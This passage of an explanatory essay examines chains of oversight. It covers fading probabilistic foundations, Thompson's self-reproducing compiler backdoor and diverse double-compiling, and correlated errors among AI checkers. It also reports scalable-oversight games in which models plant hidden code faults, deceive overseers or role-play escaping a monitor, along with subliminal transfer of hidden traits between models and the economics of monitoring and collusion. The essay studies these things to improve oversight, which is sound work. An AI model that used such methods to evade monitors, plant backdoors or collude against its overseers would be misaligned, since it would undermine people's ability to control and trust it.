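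Atkinson and Peijnenburg answer the challenge with the formula for L. In one of their examples, a bacterium has a certain trait with probability 0.99 if its mother had it, and 0.02 if its mother did not. If a bacterium called Barbara has a line of ancestors that goes back forever, we can calculate the probability that she has the trait without knowing anything about a first bacterium. It is 0.02/(1 − 0.99 + 0.02), or two thirds.

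They call this effect "fading foundations", because the starting point matters less as the chain gets longer. With a = 0.99 and b = 0.04, the limit is 0.8. If ten propositions stand between the starting point and the conclusion, the conclusion has a probability of 0.914 when the starting point is certainly true and 0.345 when it is certainly false. With 100 propositions, the figures are 0.801 and 0.796.

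The influence of the starting point also disappears when a and b vary from link to link, as long as the gap between a − b and 1 shrinks no faster than 1/n. Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this the usual class. In the exceptional class, the gap shrinks faster and the starting point always keeps some influence. The chain whose failure rate halves at each step belongs to the exceptional class, because it keeps about 98% of the first link's influence however long it gets, and if its first link is bad, every later link is bad too.

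Chains of logical proof are also an exception. If each statement implies the next, then a = 1, and a true first statement guarantees a true conclusion however long the chain is. So fading is not a reason to ignore the axioms of the first theory in a chain of theories.

### Where do the two numbers come from?

Several philosophers deny that these calculations solve the old problem. *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* accepts the arithmetic but objects that the justification doesn't come from the endless chain. Anyone who knows the two probabilities for the bacteria can deduce the figure of two thirds in a few lines, by an ordinary argument from premises. Suppose instead that someone believes Barbara has the trait because her mother had it, believes her mother had it because her grandmother did, and so on. Each belief still depends on the next for support. The probability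 is two thirds in both cases, so the figure can't show that the endless series of beliefs is justified.

*Infinite Epistemic Regress and Internalism* (2014) argues that Atkinson and Peijnenburg address a different problem, because they don't adopt all three of the assumptions that produce the traditional one. Podlaskowski and Smith (2014), in *Probabilistic regresses and the availability problem for infinitism*, distinguish calculating a chain's probability from having the reasons in it. They imagine a man, Carl, who can calculate how probable his belief is but can't understand some of the propositions in the chain. He can hardly claim those propositions as his reasons for the belief.

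Atkinson and Peijnenburg agree that Carl's calculation doesn't justify his belief. They reply that people often need to understand only a few of the reasons, because fading makes the effect of the rest of the chain too small to matter at whatever degree of accuracy they choose. With a − b = 0.95, for example, anything more than 90 links back changes the result by less than one percentage point.

Another worry is that anyone free to choose the probabilities could construct a second chain to support the opposite conclusion. Atkinson and Peijnenburg answer that the probabilities have to come from observation. A scientist can count how many daughters of mutated bacteria are mutated, but nobody can do the same for an inherited magical power in a fairy tale. If someone questions the counts, further chains of reasons can support them, and they show that the influence of starting points fades in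 such networks too.

This answer is reasonable, but anyone who gives it accepts much of what *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* claims. The person now has to trust the measured probabilities instead of the starting point. Likewise, somebody who relies on a long chain of helpers because of its recovery rate needs to know a and b for later links as well as early ones, and can't simply take these figures from links whose reliability is in doubt.

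Small errors in b, the recovery rate, also matter. With a = 0.99, a recovery rate of 5% gives a long-run probability of 83%, while a rate of 0.5% gives 33%. A laboratory can measure this rate for bacteria, but few people could say how often an untrustworthy AI system would build a trustworthy one.

A high long-run probability doesn't show that the vouching is useful either. If a = 0.99 and b = 0.96, about 99% of links are good in the long run. But a link is nearly as likely to be good after a bad link as after a good one, so careful selection adds very little to the reliability, which comes mostly from the supply of good candidates.

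### What can a relayed report add?

Often a link only passes on what the previous link reported. Information theory, the mathematical study of communication, sets a strict limit on such chains. It measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

Let X be a fact about the world, Y the first helper's report about it, and Z the second helper's report. Write I(X; Y) for the information that Y gives about X. The data-processing inequality states that if Z depends on X only through Y, then

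I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

The proof adds up the information in both reports in two ways:

1. The two reports together give the information in Y, plus whatever Z adds for someone who already has Y. Since Z depends on X only through Y, it adds nothing, and the total is I(X; Y).
2. The same total equals I(X; Z), plus whatever Y adds for someone who already has Z. That addition can't be negative.
3. So I(X; Z) is at most I(X; Y).

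Suppose a program is equally likely to have a security flaw or not, and A's verdict on it is right 90% of the time. The verdict gives about 0.53 bits of information. If B passes it on but reverses it by mistake 10% of the time, B's version is right 82% of the time and gives 0.32 bits. After nine such relays, the verdict is right 55% of the time and gives less than 0.01 bits. The formula for P(n) also describes this decline, where a = 0.9 is the chance that a correct verdict stays correct and b = 0.1 is the chance that a wrong verdict is reversed by mistake and becomes correct. L is then 0.5, the accuracy of a coin toss.

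A relay can still make a report more useful. If A's verdicts are wrong 90% of the time and B knows this, B can reverse them and be right 90% of the time. A's verdicts contained just as much information, but a person who believed them would usually have been wrong.

The inequality doesn't measure effort either. A known number determines its factors, so by this measure they add no information. But a prover that supplies the factors, or a higher-level Milawa checker that shortens a proof, can save a great deal of work without violating the inequality.

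The inequality doesn't apply when a later link has evidence of its own. B might run the program, or know from experience that such programs often have a certain flaw. If B tests the program separately, is also right 90% of the time, and makes errors independent of A's, the two verdicts together give 0.74 bits. When they agree, they are right 98.8% of the time. The auditor who counted the cash in the vault also added information this way, as did the public logs that let website owners look for false certificates.

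Fresh evidence can also let a chain recover when it couldn't on its own. Take a chain with a = 0.99 and b = 0, in which a bad link always chooses a bad successor. Suppose an outside inspector examines every new link, finds half of the bad ones and replaces them with good ones. The recovery rate b rises from 0 to 0.5, and a rises to 0.995. In the long run 99% of links are good, compared with none without the inspector. Even if the inspector finds only a tenth of the bad links, about 92% are good in the long run.

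These figures assume that a later inspection may catch a flaw that an earlier one missed. But the inspector may never be able to detect some flaws. If a tenth of all failures are of this kind, each new link has about a 0.1% chance of introducing one, and no later inspection removes it. After 1,000 links, the chance that the chain has no such flaw is about 37%.

### A flaw that copies itself

In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson gave an example of a flaw that inspection misses every time. It involves compilers, which translate human-readable source code into the machine code that a computer runs. Programmers usually build a new version of a compiler with an older one, so compilers form a chain.

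Thompson described a compiler that an attacker has secretly changed in two ways. It adds a back door when it compiles the program that checks passwords, and it adds both changes when it compiles a compiler. The attacker can then delete the changes from the source code, but anyone who uses the changed compiler to build a new one from this clean source gets another changed compiler.

Thompson built such a compiler and let some colleagues copy it. They never found the back door, although they noticed that the compiler grew each time it compiled itself.

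Reading the source code gives no information about the flaw, because the source is the same whether or not the compiler is flawed. Thompson concluded that people can't fully trust code they didn't write, and suggested that trusting the authors may matter more than inspecting the program. Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes him as adding that someone could plant a similar flaw in other programs that handle programs, or even in a processor's built-in code. The flaw is harder to detect at lower levels.

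If we ignore ordinary mistakes, a is 1 and b is 0 in the two-number model, because a sound compiler turns clean source into another sound compiler and a flawed one always produces another flawed one. The formula for L then gives 0/0, since the chain has no single value at which it settles. The first compiler determines whether all the later ones are sound, however long the chain.

In a 1974 security evaluation of the Multics operating system, Paul Karger and Roger Schell had already considered flaws hidden in a compiler. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) cites their evaluation.

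In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) developed a way to detect the attack using a second compiler from outside the chain. The method starts with a compiler's source code and a suspect machine-code version supposedly built by compiling that source with itself.

1. They compile the source with the second compiler. The resulting program may look quite different from the suspect one as machine code, but it should behave as the source specifies.
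2. They use this new program to compile the same source again.
3. They compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler is faithful to its source, it and the program from step 1 are translations of the same instructions. Given the same input, they should produce the same output, so the files in step 3 should match. If the suspect compiler contains Thompson's flaw, the files should differ, because the program from step 1 was compiled without it. Harmless differences can also appear, such as a date that the compiler writes into its output, so programmers have to remove these first.

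The second compiler can have flaws, as long as none of them affects this compilation in the same way as a flaw in the first. The tester can choose the second compiler long after the attack, which makes it hard for the attacker to prepare for every possible choice.

Passing the test shows only that the machine code matches the source. The source may still contain a back door, although people can now usefully look for it there. In 2024 programmers found a back door in xz, a widely used compression tool. A co-maintainer of the project had created and signed the release files that contained part of it, and even a compiler that nobody had tampered with would have translated it faithfully.

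Another approach is to make the first link small enough to inspect. The developers of GNU Guix, a system for building and installing software, have traced a network of more than 22,000 components back to a program of 357 bytes. A specialist can read all of a program that short, as they can the lowest level of Milawa.

### Three checkers instead of one

A second compiler helps because the same flaw would have to be in both. If each has an independent 1% chance of containing it, the chance that both do is 1 in 10,000. If the first compiler compiled the second, that chance could be close to 1%.

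The same arithmetic applies to people or AI models that check a piece of work. Suppose each of three checkers is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that all three are right is 0.9³ = 0.729, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243. The majority is right 97.2% of the time, so its error rate is 2.8%, compared with a single checker's 10%.

The arrangement of the checkers matters. If A vouches for B, B vouches for C, and C gives the answer, and each is independently right 90% of the time, a result that needs all three to be right is reliable only 72.9% of the time. Three separate verdicts on the same work are much better than three that depend on each other.

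If the aim is to catch every flaw, the person can instead reject the work whenever any checker objects. Three independent checkers all miss a given flaw only once in 1,000 cases. But if each checker also wrongly objects to 10% of sound work, the person rejects about 27% of it.

Both gains shrink when the errors coincide. In the simplest model, the three checkers act as a single checker in some share of cases and judge independently in the rest.

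| Share of cases in which all three act as one | Majority is wrong | All three miss a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

Even a 10% overlap between checkers makes them about eleven times as likely to all miss a flaw. Adding more checkers with the same overlap doesn't solve the problem. If the overlap makes them all reach the same verdict in half of all cases, their majority will be wrong at least 5% of the time, however many there are.

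Checkers can also fail together without contact or a common origin, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose each checker is right in 99% of easy cases and 54% of hard ones, and a fifth of all cases are hard. Each is right 90% of the time overall, but a majority of three is wrong in 8.8% of cases, nearly as often as a single checker. If each were right in fewer than half of the hard cases, a majority would do worse on them than one checker alone. The person can't detect this from each checker's average accuracy and has to compare which cases the checkers get wrong.

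Identical copies of an AI model that give the same answer to the same input belong in the last row of the table, so two of the three add nothing. Different models may do better, but researchers have measured considerable overlap in their errors, and one model can pick up traits from another by training on its output. A human expert, an automatic test and a model from another company have fewer weaknesses in common, but all three can still approve a faulty program if they check it against the same mistaken description of what it should do.

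## What have experiments with chains of AI overseers found?

The reliability figures in the last section were mostly invented, but researchers have measured how often a weaker model catches a stronger one, what a model passes on to the models it trains, and how often different models make the same mistake. The oversight experiments have mostly tested one link at a time.

### Four games between an overseer and its opponent

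In nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often this would work, using four games between language models in which an opponent tries to get past an overseer.

- **Mafia** is a party game in which five villagers try to work out from conversation which sixth player is secretly working against them. The villagers are the overseers, so the game measures how well models detect a deceptive speaker.
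- **Debate** measures whether a judge can pick the right answer after two models have argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge cannot see the text that the questions are about.
- **Backdoor Code** measures whether an overseer can tell that a program contains a hidden fault. The opponent adds the fault to a solution to one of 225 competition problems, and the overseer decides by a majority of five verdicts.
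- **Wargames** is a written role-play about a company that is close to building AGI. One model plays an AI that tries to escape, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates the events and decides whether the AI escaped. Each pair of models played 50 games.

Every model received two ratings in each game, one as overseer and one as opponent. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which an overseer rated E beats an opponent rated H with probability

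1/(1 + 10^((H − E)/400)).

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points gives about 91%. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, which they measured by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers.

The researchers expected a model's skill at a game to stay flat until the model is able enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off when more ability no longer helps. A simple counting game with a known best strategy showed this pattern. They fitted such curves to the four oversight games and used the sloping parts to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points more able than the first overseer.

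| Game | Overseers, as general ability rises | Opponents, as general ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Improve faster | Improve | 13.5% |
| Debate | Improve | Stay about the same | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Improve slowly | Improve faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Improve | Stay about the same | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, but its 51.7% is hardly better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time. In the other games, a random player almost never wins.

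The result for Backdoor Code partly reflects programming skill. Stronger opponents won more often because they were more likely to produce a program that worked and contained the intended fault. When they did, overseers caught them about as often as they caught weaker opponents.

The 14 models in these games had general ratings between 1103 and 1377, a range of 274 points, so the estimates for a 400-point gap depend on extending the fitted lines beyond the data. They also assume that the developers choose the best number of intermediate overseers.

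### When do intermediate overseers help?

Engels and colleagues divide the gap in general ability into n equal steps. The overseer has to succeed at every step, so the recovery rate is zero.

Let G be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final model. Let D be the final model's rating as an opponent in the game minus the first overseer's rating as an overseer. Suppose each extra point of general ability adds one point to both kinds of rating.

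1. An opponent with the same general ability as the first overseer is G points less able than the final model. Its lead in the game is therefore D − G, which is negative if the overseer is ahead.
2. At each step the opponent is G/n points more able than its overseer, so its lead is D − G + G/n.
3. The Elo formula turns this lead into the overseer's chance of success at one step.
4. Multiplying the chances for all n steps gives

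p(n) = [1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400)]^(−n).

The table shows the results for a general gap of 800 points.

| Steps | Chance that every step succeeds, D = 0 | Chance that every step succeeds, D = 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 83% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 88% | 0.002% |
| 20 | 78% | Practically zero |

An overseer leads an equally able opponent by 800 points and beats it 99% of the time. If the opponent is 800 points more able, overseeing it in a single step uses up that lead and leaves the overseer with even odds. Splitting the gap into two steps leaves a lead of 400 points at each, and the chance of winning both is 0.91 × 0.91, or about 83%. Five steps are better still, but beyond that, smaller steps add little safety and each extra step is another chance to fail.

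When D is 1000, the opponent leads an equally able overseer by 200 points and wins 76% of the time. Smaller steps don't remove this disadvantage, so adding steps only makes failure more likely.

Having the advantage at equal ability is necessary for intermediate overseers to help, but it isn't always enough. Let q be the odds against an overseer that faces an equally able opponent, so q = 10^((D − G)/400). The formula implies that two steps beat one exactly when

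q + 2 × 10^(−G/800) < 1.

For a gap of 800 points, two steps are better than one only if the overseer beats an equally able opponent more than 56% of the time. For a gap of 400 points, the overseer must win more than 73% of the time. If the gap is 240 points or less, two steps are never better than one. Armstrong's chain of small steps therefore makes sense in this model only if the total gap is large and overseeing is easier than evading oversight.

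In the real games, the slopes differed between overseers and opponents. Overseers gain more from general ability than opponents do in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, so the best number of steps grows with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for a middle range of gaps, but one step is best for larger gaps because opponents improve faster and eventually gain the advantage.

These are predictions about chains, since Engels and colleagues tested only single steps. They multiplied the probabilities as if the steps were independent, although an overseer may miss the same flaw as the one before it. They also assumed that a successful step produces the next trusted overseer. In the games, success only meant catching or stopping an opponent, and catching a dishonest model doesn't make it honest. The opponents were playing a role the researchers had given them, and all the models were much weaker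 than those of late 2026.

Companies would probably have to repeat the whole process for later systems. Engels and colleagues point out that if any failure means a permanent loss of control, the chance of keeping control falls exponentially with the number of repetitions.

### The person at the start

In most proposals, the first overseer is a person. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well people judge answers from a model they know is usually right. They asked 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers and let them discuss each question with GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half the participants first read GPT-4's arguments for both answers. This helped them on the questions GPT-4 got wrong but gave no overall advantage.

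In a second study, participants checked GPT-4's answers by searching online, and some also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to do so. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong.

An earlier experiment had found that people working with a model did better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, participants were less likely to be right if they continued past the first exchange. They may have asked more about the harder questions. But much of the earlier success could also have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, so it would add less as models improve.

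### Training through intermediate models

An overseer can also help to train the next model. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker model labels examples, and a stronger model trains on those labels, including the wrong ones. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI found that labels from a GPT-2-level model could improve a GPT-4-level model on several language tasks, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) recounts. The stronger model can outperform the weaker one because it already has relevant knowledge that the labels help to bring out. Burns and colleagues also tried bootstrapping, in which each model labels data for a slightly larger one, and found that it helped on chess puzzles.

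In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) tested a longer chain on chess puzzles. They started with a model of 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which solved 6.9% of the puzzles, and used each student as the teacher of a larger one. In some runs they trained students only on the labels that a filter scored as most likely to be correct. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles that students of three sizes solved.

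| How the student was trained | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered labels, directly from the smallest model | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Unfiltered labels, through the chain | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Filtered labels, directly from the smallest model | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Filtered labels, through the chain | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| The puzzles' official answers | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

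For the largest student, the chain added only 1 percentage point without the filter but about 4 with it. The chain was also better than filtered labels taken directly from the 8-billion-parameter model, which gave 46.1%.

Part of this gain comes from information outside the chain. The filter is a small network that estimates from the teacher's internal activity whether a label is correct. Uzunoğlu and colleagues needed puzzles whose answers they already knew to train it. The filter worked on new questions of a familiar kind, but less well when the kind of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. Developers could therefore struggle to build such a filter for work where nobody can supply correct answers to similar problems.

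Students trained on filtered labels sometimes did better than those trained on the official answers. About 95% of the filtered labels matched the official answers, and when the two differed, a chess program often rated the teacher's move higher. The choice of puzzles mattered more than the labels. When the researchers kept the filtered puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official ones, the largest student still solved 43.6%, compared with 44.1% with the teacher's moves.

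Other results are less encouraging. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) argues that, in its mathematical model, training on weak labels doesn't reliably lead to the right answers, because the student model's earlier training and the weak labels are both biased, and combining them generally doesn't remove the bias. In one of its tests, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models.

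In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained 12 student-teacher pairs of models on 15 datasets and found that students gained more on tasks where their mistakes were less similar to their teachers'. Small steps between closely related models may therefore be easier to oversee but leave the student less to gain.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

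A student can also pick up traits from its teacher that have nothing to do with the task. Alex Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment:

1. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, such as owls.
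2. The teacher continued lists of random numbers. The researchers discarded any output that wasn't a properly formatted list and kept 10,000 examples.
3. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on these numbers.
4. They asked this student for its favourite animal and compared its answers with those of a control student, which had trained on numbers from a teacher with no special instruction.

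Students whose teachers favoured an animal generally named that animal more often than the controls did. The effect was larger for politicians. One student named its teacher's favourite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But a few students became less likely to name their teacher's animal, and one of the three models tested, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect.

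Inspecting the data would probably not have revealed the trait. A simple statistical classifier scored 0.53 at distinguishing a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, extended this to a chain of ten students. They trained a teacher to prefer owls, then trained the first student on numbers the teacher generated, the second on numbers the first student generated, and so on. Every student started as a fresh copy of the original model, so the preference could reach it only through the numbers.

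The teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The first students did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%, while the original model never did in 300 answers. The trait faded more slowly further down the chain, with early students keeping on average about 86% of the previous student's rate and later ones about 93%. Vo and colleagues can't tell whether the rate would eventually reach zero. They ran three chains and chose two of the teachers because an unusually large share of those teachers' output passed the filter, so other chains may lose the trait faster.

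An overseer that tests only a model's answers can miss such a trait completely if it tests under the wrong conditions. The students had trained with the model's standard opening instruction in place. When Vo and colleagues removed it, the tenth students never mentioned owls in 180 answers. But their internal activity was still shifted in the direction of the owl-loving teachers on every question. When the researchers added a tenth student's internal shift to the original model, that model began to mention owls, even without the opening instruction.

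Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, think the effect is too fragile to pass on traits reliably. LoRA saves compute by training a small addition to a model and leaving the original unchanged. They found that the effect depended on the size of this addition and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the opening instruction. One student model mentioned wolves in about 50% of answers when given the instruction it had trained on, but in 13% when given none, close to the original model's 9%.

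Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained all the weights of a small model, so LoRA isn't always necessary. They also found a much weaker effect when the teacher and student started as different models. The table shows how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control, and how much its probability of naming that animal rose in those cases.

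| Teacher and student | Share of runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 |

In all these experiments, the student trained on a teacher's output or predictions. Overseers more often only score a student's own work. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, showed that scores alone can pass on a judge's preferences. Their students wrote lists of numbers or made-up words, and a judge with a hidden preference for some animal scored them. The students never saw anything the judge wrote. In 17 of 48 versions of the experiment, the student's preferences moved measurably toward the judge's animal. The shifts were small, typically changing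 the relative probability of two animal names by about 7%, and the student's answers often stayed the same. But when the judges liked rude, harsh or persuasive writing, some of these undesirable traits did reach the students' answers.

Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family, and Tang and colleagues found weak effects between families. These results are a reason to choose an overseer that isn't closely related to the model it trains. They don't rule out transfer through ordinary text, which can carry more information than numbers.

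### Do different models make different mistakes?

An unrelated overseer may still have the same blind spots. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers on two large sets of multiple-choice results. Among the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

| Set of results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
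|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Part of this could be due to mistakes in the answer key, since two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error when the key is wrong.

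A model that judges another without an answer key accepts more mistakes when the two tend to make the same ones. Suppose the judge would be wrong on half of the questions that the other model gets wrong. If both choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the judge accepts 30% of the other model's mistakes. If they agreed only by chance among three wrong answers, it would accept about 17%.

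Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. They underestimated stronger models, because a judge marks a correct answer wrong if its own answer is different. In a chain of increasingly capable models, an overseer could therefore reject good successors as well as accept bad ones.

Earlier studies had found that models prefer their own writing when they act as judges. Many rankings therefore exclude the judge from the models it scores. Goel and colleagues tested whether this is enough by having 9 judges mark the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. They measured how similar each model was to its judge with

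(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance).

The correction for chance matters because accurate models often agree even if they are unrelated. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they actually match on 91%, the formula gives (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5, or half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Goel and colleagues' full measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models prefer and how confident they are.

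Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this reflects real quality, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues corrected for accuracy, the correlation was lower but still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model's answers to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model's answers 67% of the time. But the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

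Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. If this continues, replacing one strong overseer with another from a different company will add less and less independent evidence.

Majority votes have the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question wrongly on a test of Colombian law, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models in the vote may explain some of the difference. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but someone who didn't already know the answer had no reliable way to tell which model.

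## Who watches the last watcher when every link has its own interests?

The overseers in the last section could fail together without any of them intending to. People and companies may also let a fault pass because they gain from it. Economists model this as a relationship between a principal, who sets the rules and pays, and agents, who know or do things the principal can't see. In these models, a chain adds something if it leaves the principal better off than dealing with every agent directly.

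### Cutting out the middle ranks

Roger Myerson and other economists developed the revelation principle in the 1970s. It implies that a principal who can commit to rules and communicate freely never needs a chain of command:

1. Take any hierarchy in which each member acts in their own interest, given what the others do.
2. The principal instead asks each member privately what they know, and promises to do on their behalf what they would have done in the hierarchy.
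3. A member who lies gets the result of acting in the hierarchy as if they knew something else. They could have done that before, and it didn't pay.
4. Nobody gains by lying, so the principal can get the same result as the hierarchy did.

A middle rank can even do harm. Suppose a company values a repair at $100, and the repair is equally likely to cost the mechanic $20 or $50. Only the mechanic knows which. If the company deals with the mechanic directly, its best offer is $50, which the mechanic always accepts, so the company gains $50.

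Now suppose the company pays a contractor a fixed price for a finished repair, and the contractor makes the offer to the mechanic. At a price of $50, the contractor offers only $20, because that earns $30 half the time and offering $50 earns nothing. The company would have to pay $80 to get the contractor to offer $50. The company does better by paying $20 and getting the repair half the time, for an average gain of $40.

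A penalty solves this. If the contractor also owes $40 for a missed repair, offering the mechanic $20 loses the contractor money on average. The contractor offers $50 instead, and the company again gains $50, but no more. *Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts* (Nahum Melumad, Dilip Mookherjee and Stefan Reichelstein, 1995) gives general conditions under which a chain does as well as direct dealing.

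### When ranks help

The same three economists showed in 1997 that delegation can do better when contracts can distinguish only a few cases, because a manager on the spot can respond to details that would never reach the principal. Delegation can also help when attention is limited. Anthropic's staff can review the 50 or so most urgent transcripts each week only because a monitor picks them out.

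Ranks also help when the principal can't commit to inspecting. Suppose an inspection costs a company $10 and always detects shirking, and each case it catches saves $50. If staff never shirked, inspections would be a waste, so the company would stop them and staff would start to shirk. In equilibrium, staff shirk 20% of the time, because at that rate an inspection saves on average exactly what it costs (0.2 × $50 = $10).

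A supervisor who pays $10 for each inspection and earns $500 for each case of shirking found will keep inspecting until shirking falls to 2%, when the average reward only covers the cost of an inspection (0.02 × $500 = $10). The company could do as well by promising to inspect at random, but staff can't see whether it keeps that promise. Roland Strausz showed in *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship* (1997) that a principal can gain by hiring a supervisor when nobody can observe the principal's own monitoring.

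### A bribe against a reward

A reward of $500 also tempts the supervisor and a worker to stage a violation and split the money. The revelation principle in its usual form assumes that members of a hierarchy can't make such secret deals. Jean Tirole studied them in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), using a model with a principal, a supervisor and an agent. The agent knows how difficult the work is. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of this, which he can hide but not forge.

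In a simplified case, a job costs a builder either $60,000 or $100,000, with equal probability, and the company needs it done either way. Without a supervisor, the company has to pay $100,000, so a builder with low costs keeps $40,000. When costs are low, a supervisor finds proof half the time, or on a quarter of all jobs. If the supervisor is honest, the company pays $60,000 on those jobs, saving an average of $10,000 per job across all jobs.

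But the builder would pay up to $40,000 to keep the proof hidden. If the company matches this with a reward, it pays $100,000 in total and saves nothing. Bribes are risky and hard to spend, so a bribe of $40,000 may be worth only $28,000 to the supervisor, and a reward of $28,000 is then enough. The company pays $88,000 on those jobs and saves $3,000 per job on average. Although nobody has paid a bribe, the threat of collusion has cost the company $7,000 of the $10,000.

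The company could recover this $7,000 by cutting the supervisor's fixed wage by the same amount. But Tirole's supervisor dislikes risk and wants extra pay for an uncertain income. The company also can't recover the full amount if the wage is too low to cut by that much.

### Who checks the supervisor?

Hiring a second supervisor to watch the first raises the same question about the second. In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz proposed that the last monitor should own whatever is left after everyone else has been paid, so that a careless monitor loses their own money. This works only for failures that reduce the monitor's income. An owner also faces the problem in the inspection example, where checking is wasted effort if staff behave well.

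Leonid Hurwicz took up the question in his 2007 Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* One way to avoid a last guardian is a circle, in which A watches B, B watches C and C watches A. Suppose each can take a bribe of $100 and loses $300 if their watcher reports it. Nobody takes a bribe if each expects a report more than a third of the time, but everyone takes one if they all expect no reports. A circle can therefore sustain either honesty or corruption, depending on what the watchers expect.

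When everyone behaves, a monitor who reports "no violation" without looking is always right. David Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) proposes that the principal secretly ask a worker to break the rules now and then, and pay the monitor according to whether the monitor catches it. Suppose looking costs the monitor $10, and the principal plants a violation in 5% of cases. If the monitor loses $300 for missing one, not looking costs $15 per case on average, so the monitor looks. If the principal plants violations in only 1% of cases, the penalty has to exceed $1,000.

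A principal can test a monitor by planting violations and checking whether the monitor reports them. The principal already knows the right answer in these cases, so no second monitor is needed to check the first one's work. The method fails if the worker warns the monitor or if planted violations look different from real ones.

### Outside assessors at AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. In effect, these evaluators supervise the company for the public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) justifies the extra link by saying that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The evaluators can see the evidence and report their conclusions.

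An outside reader can find flaws in a developer's argument and add evidence of its own. In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). It found that a staff survey provided little evidence and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

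Evaluators can also compare a company's public and private accounts. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

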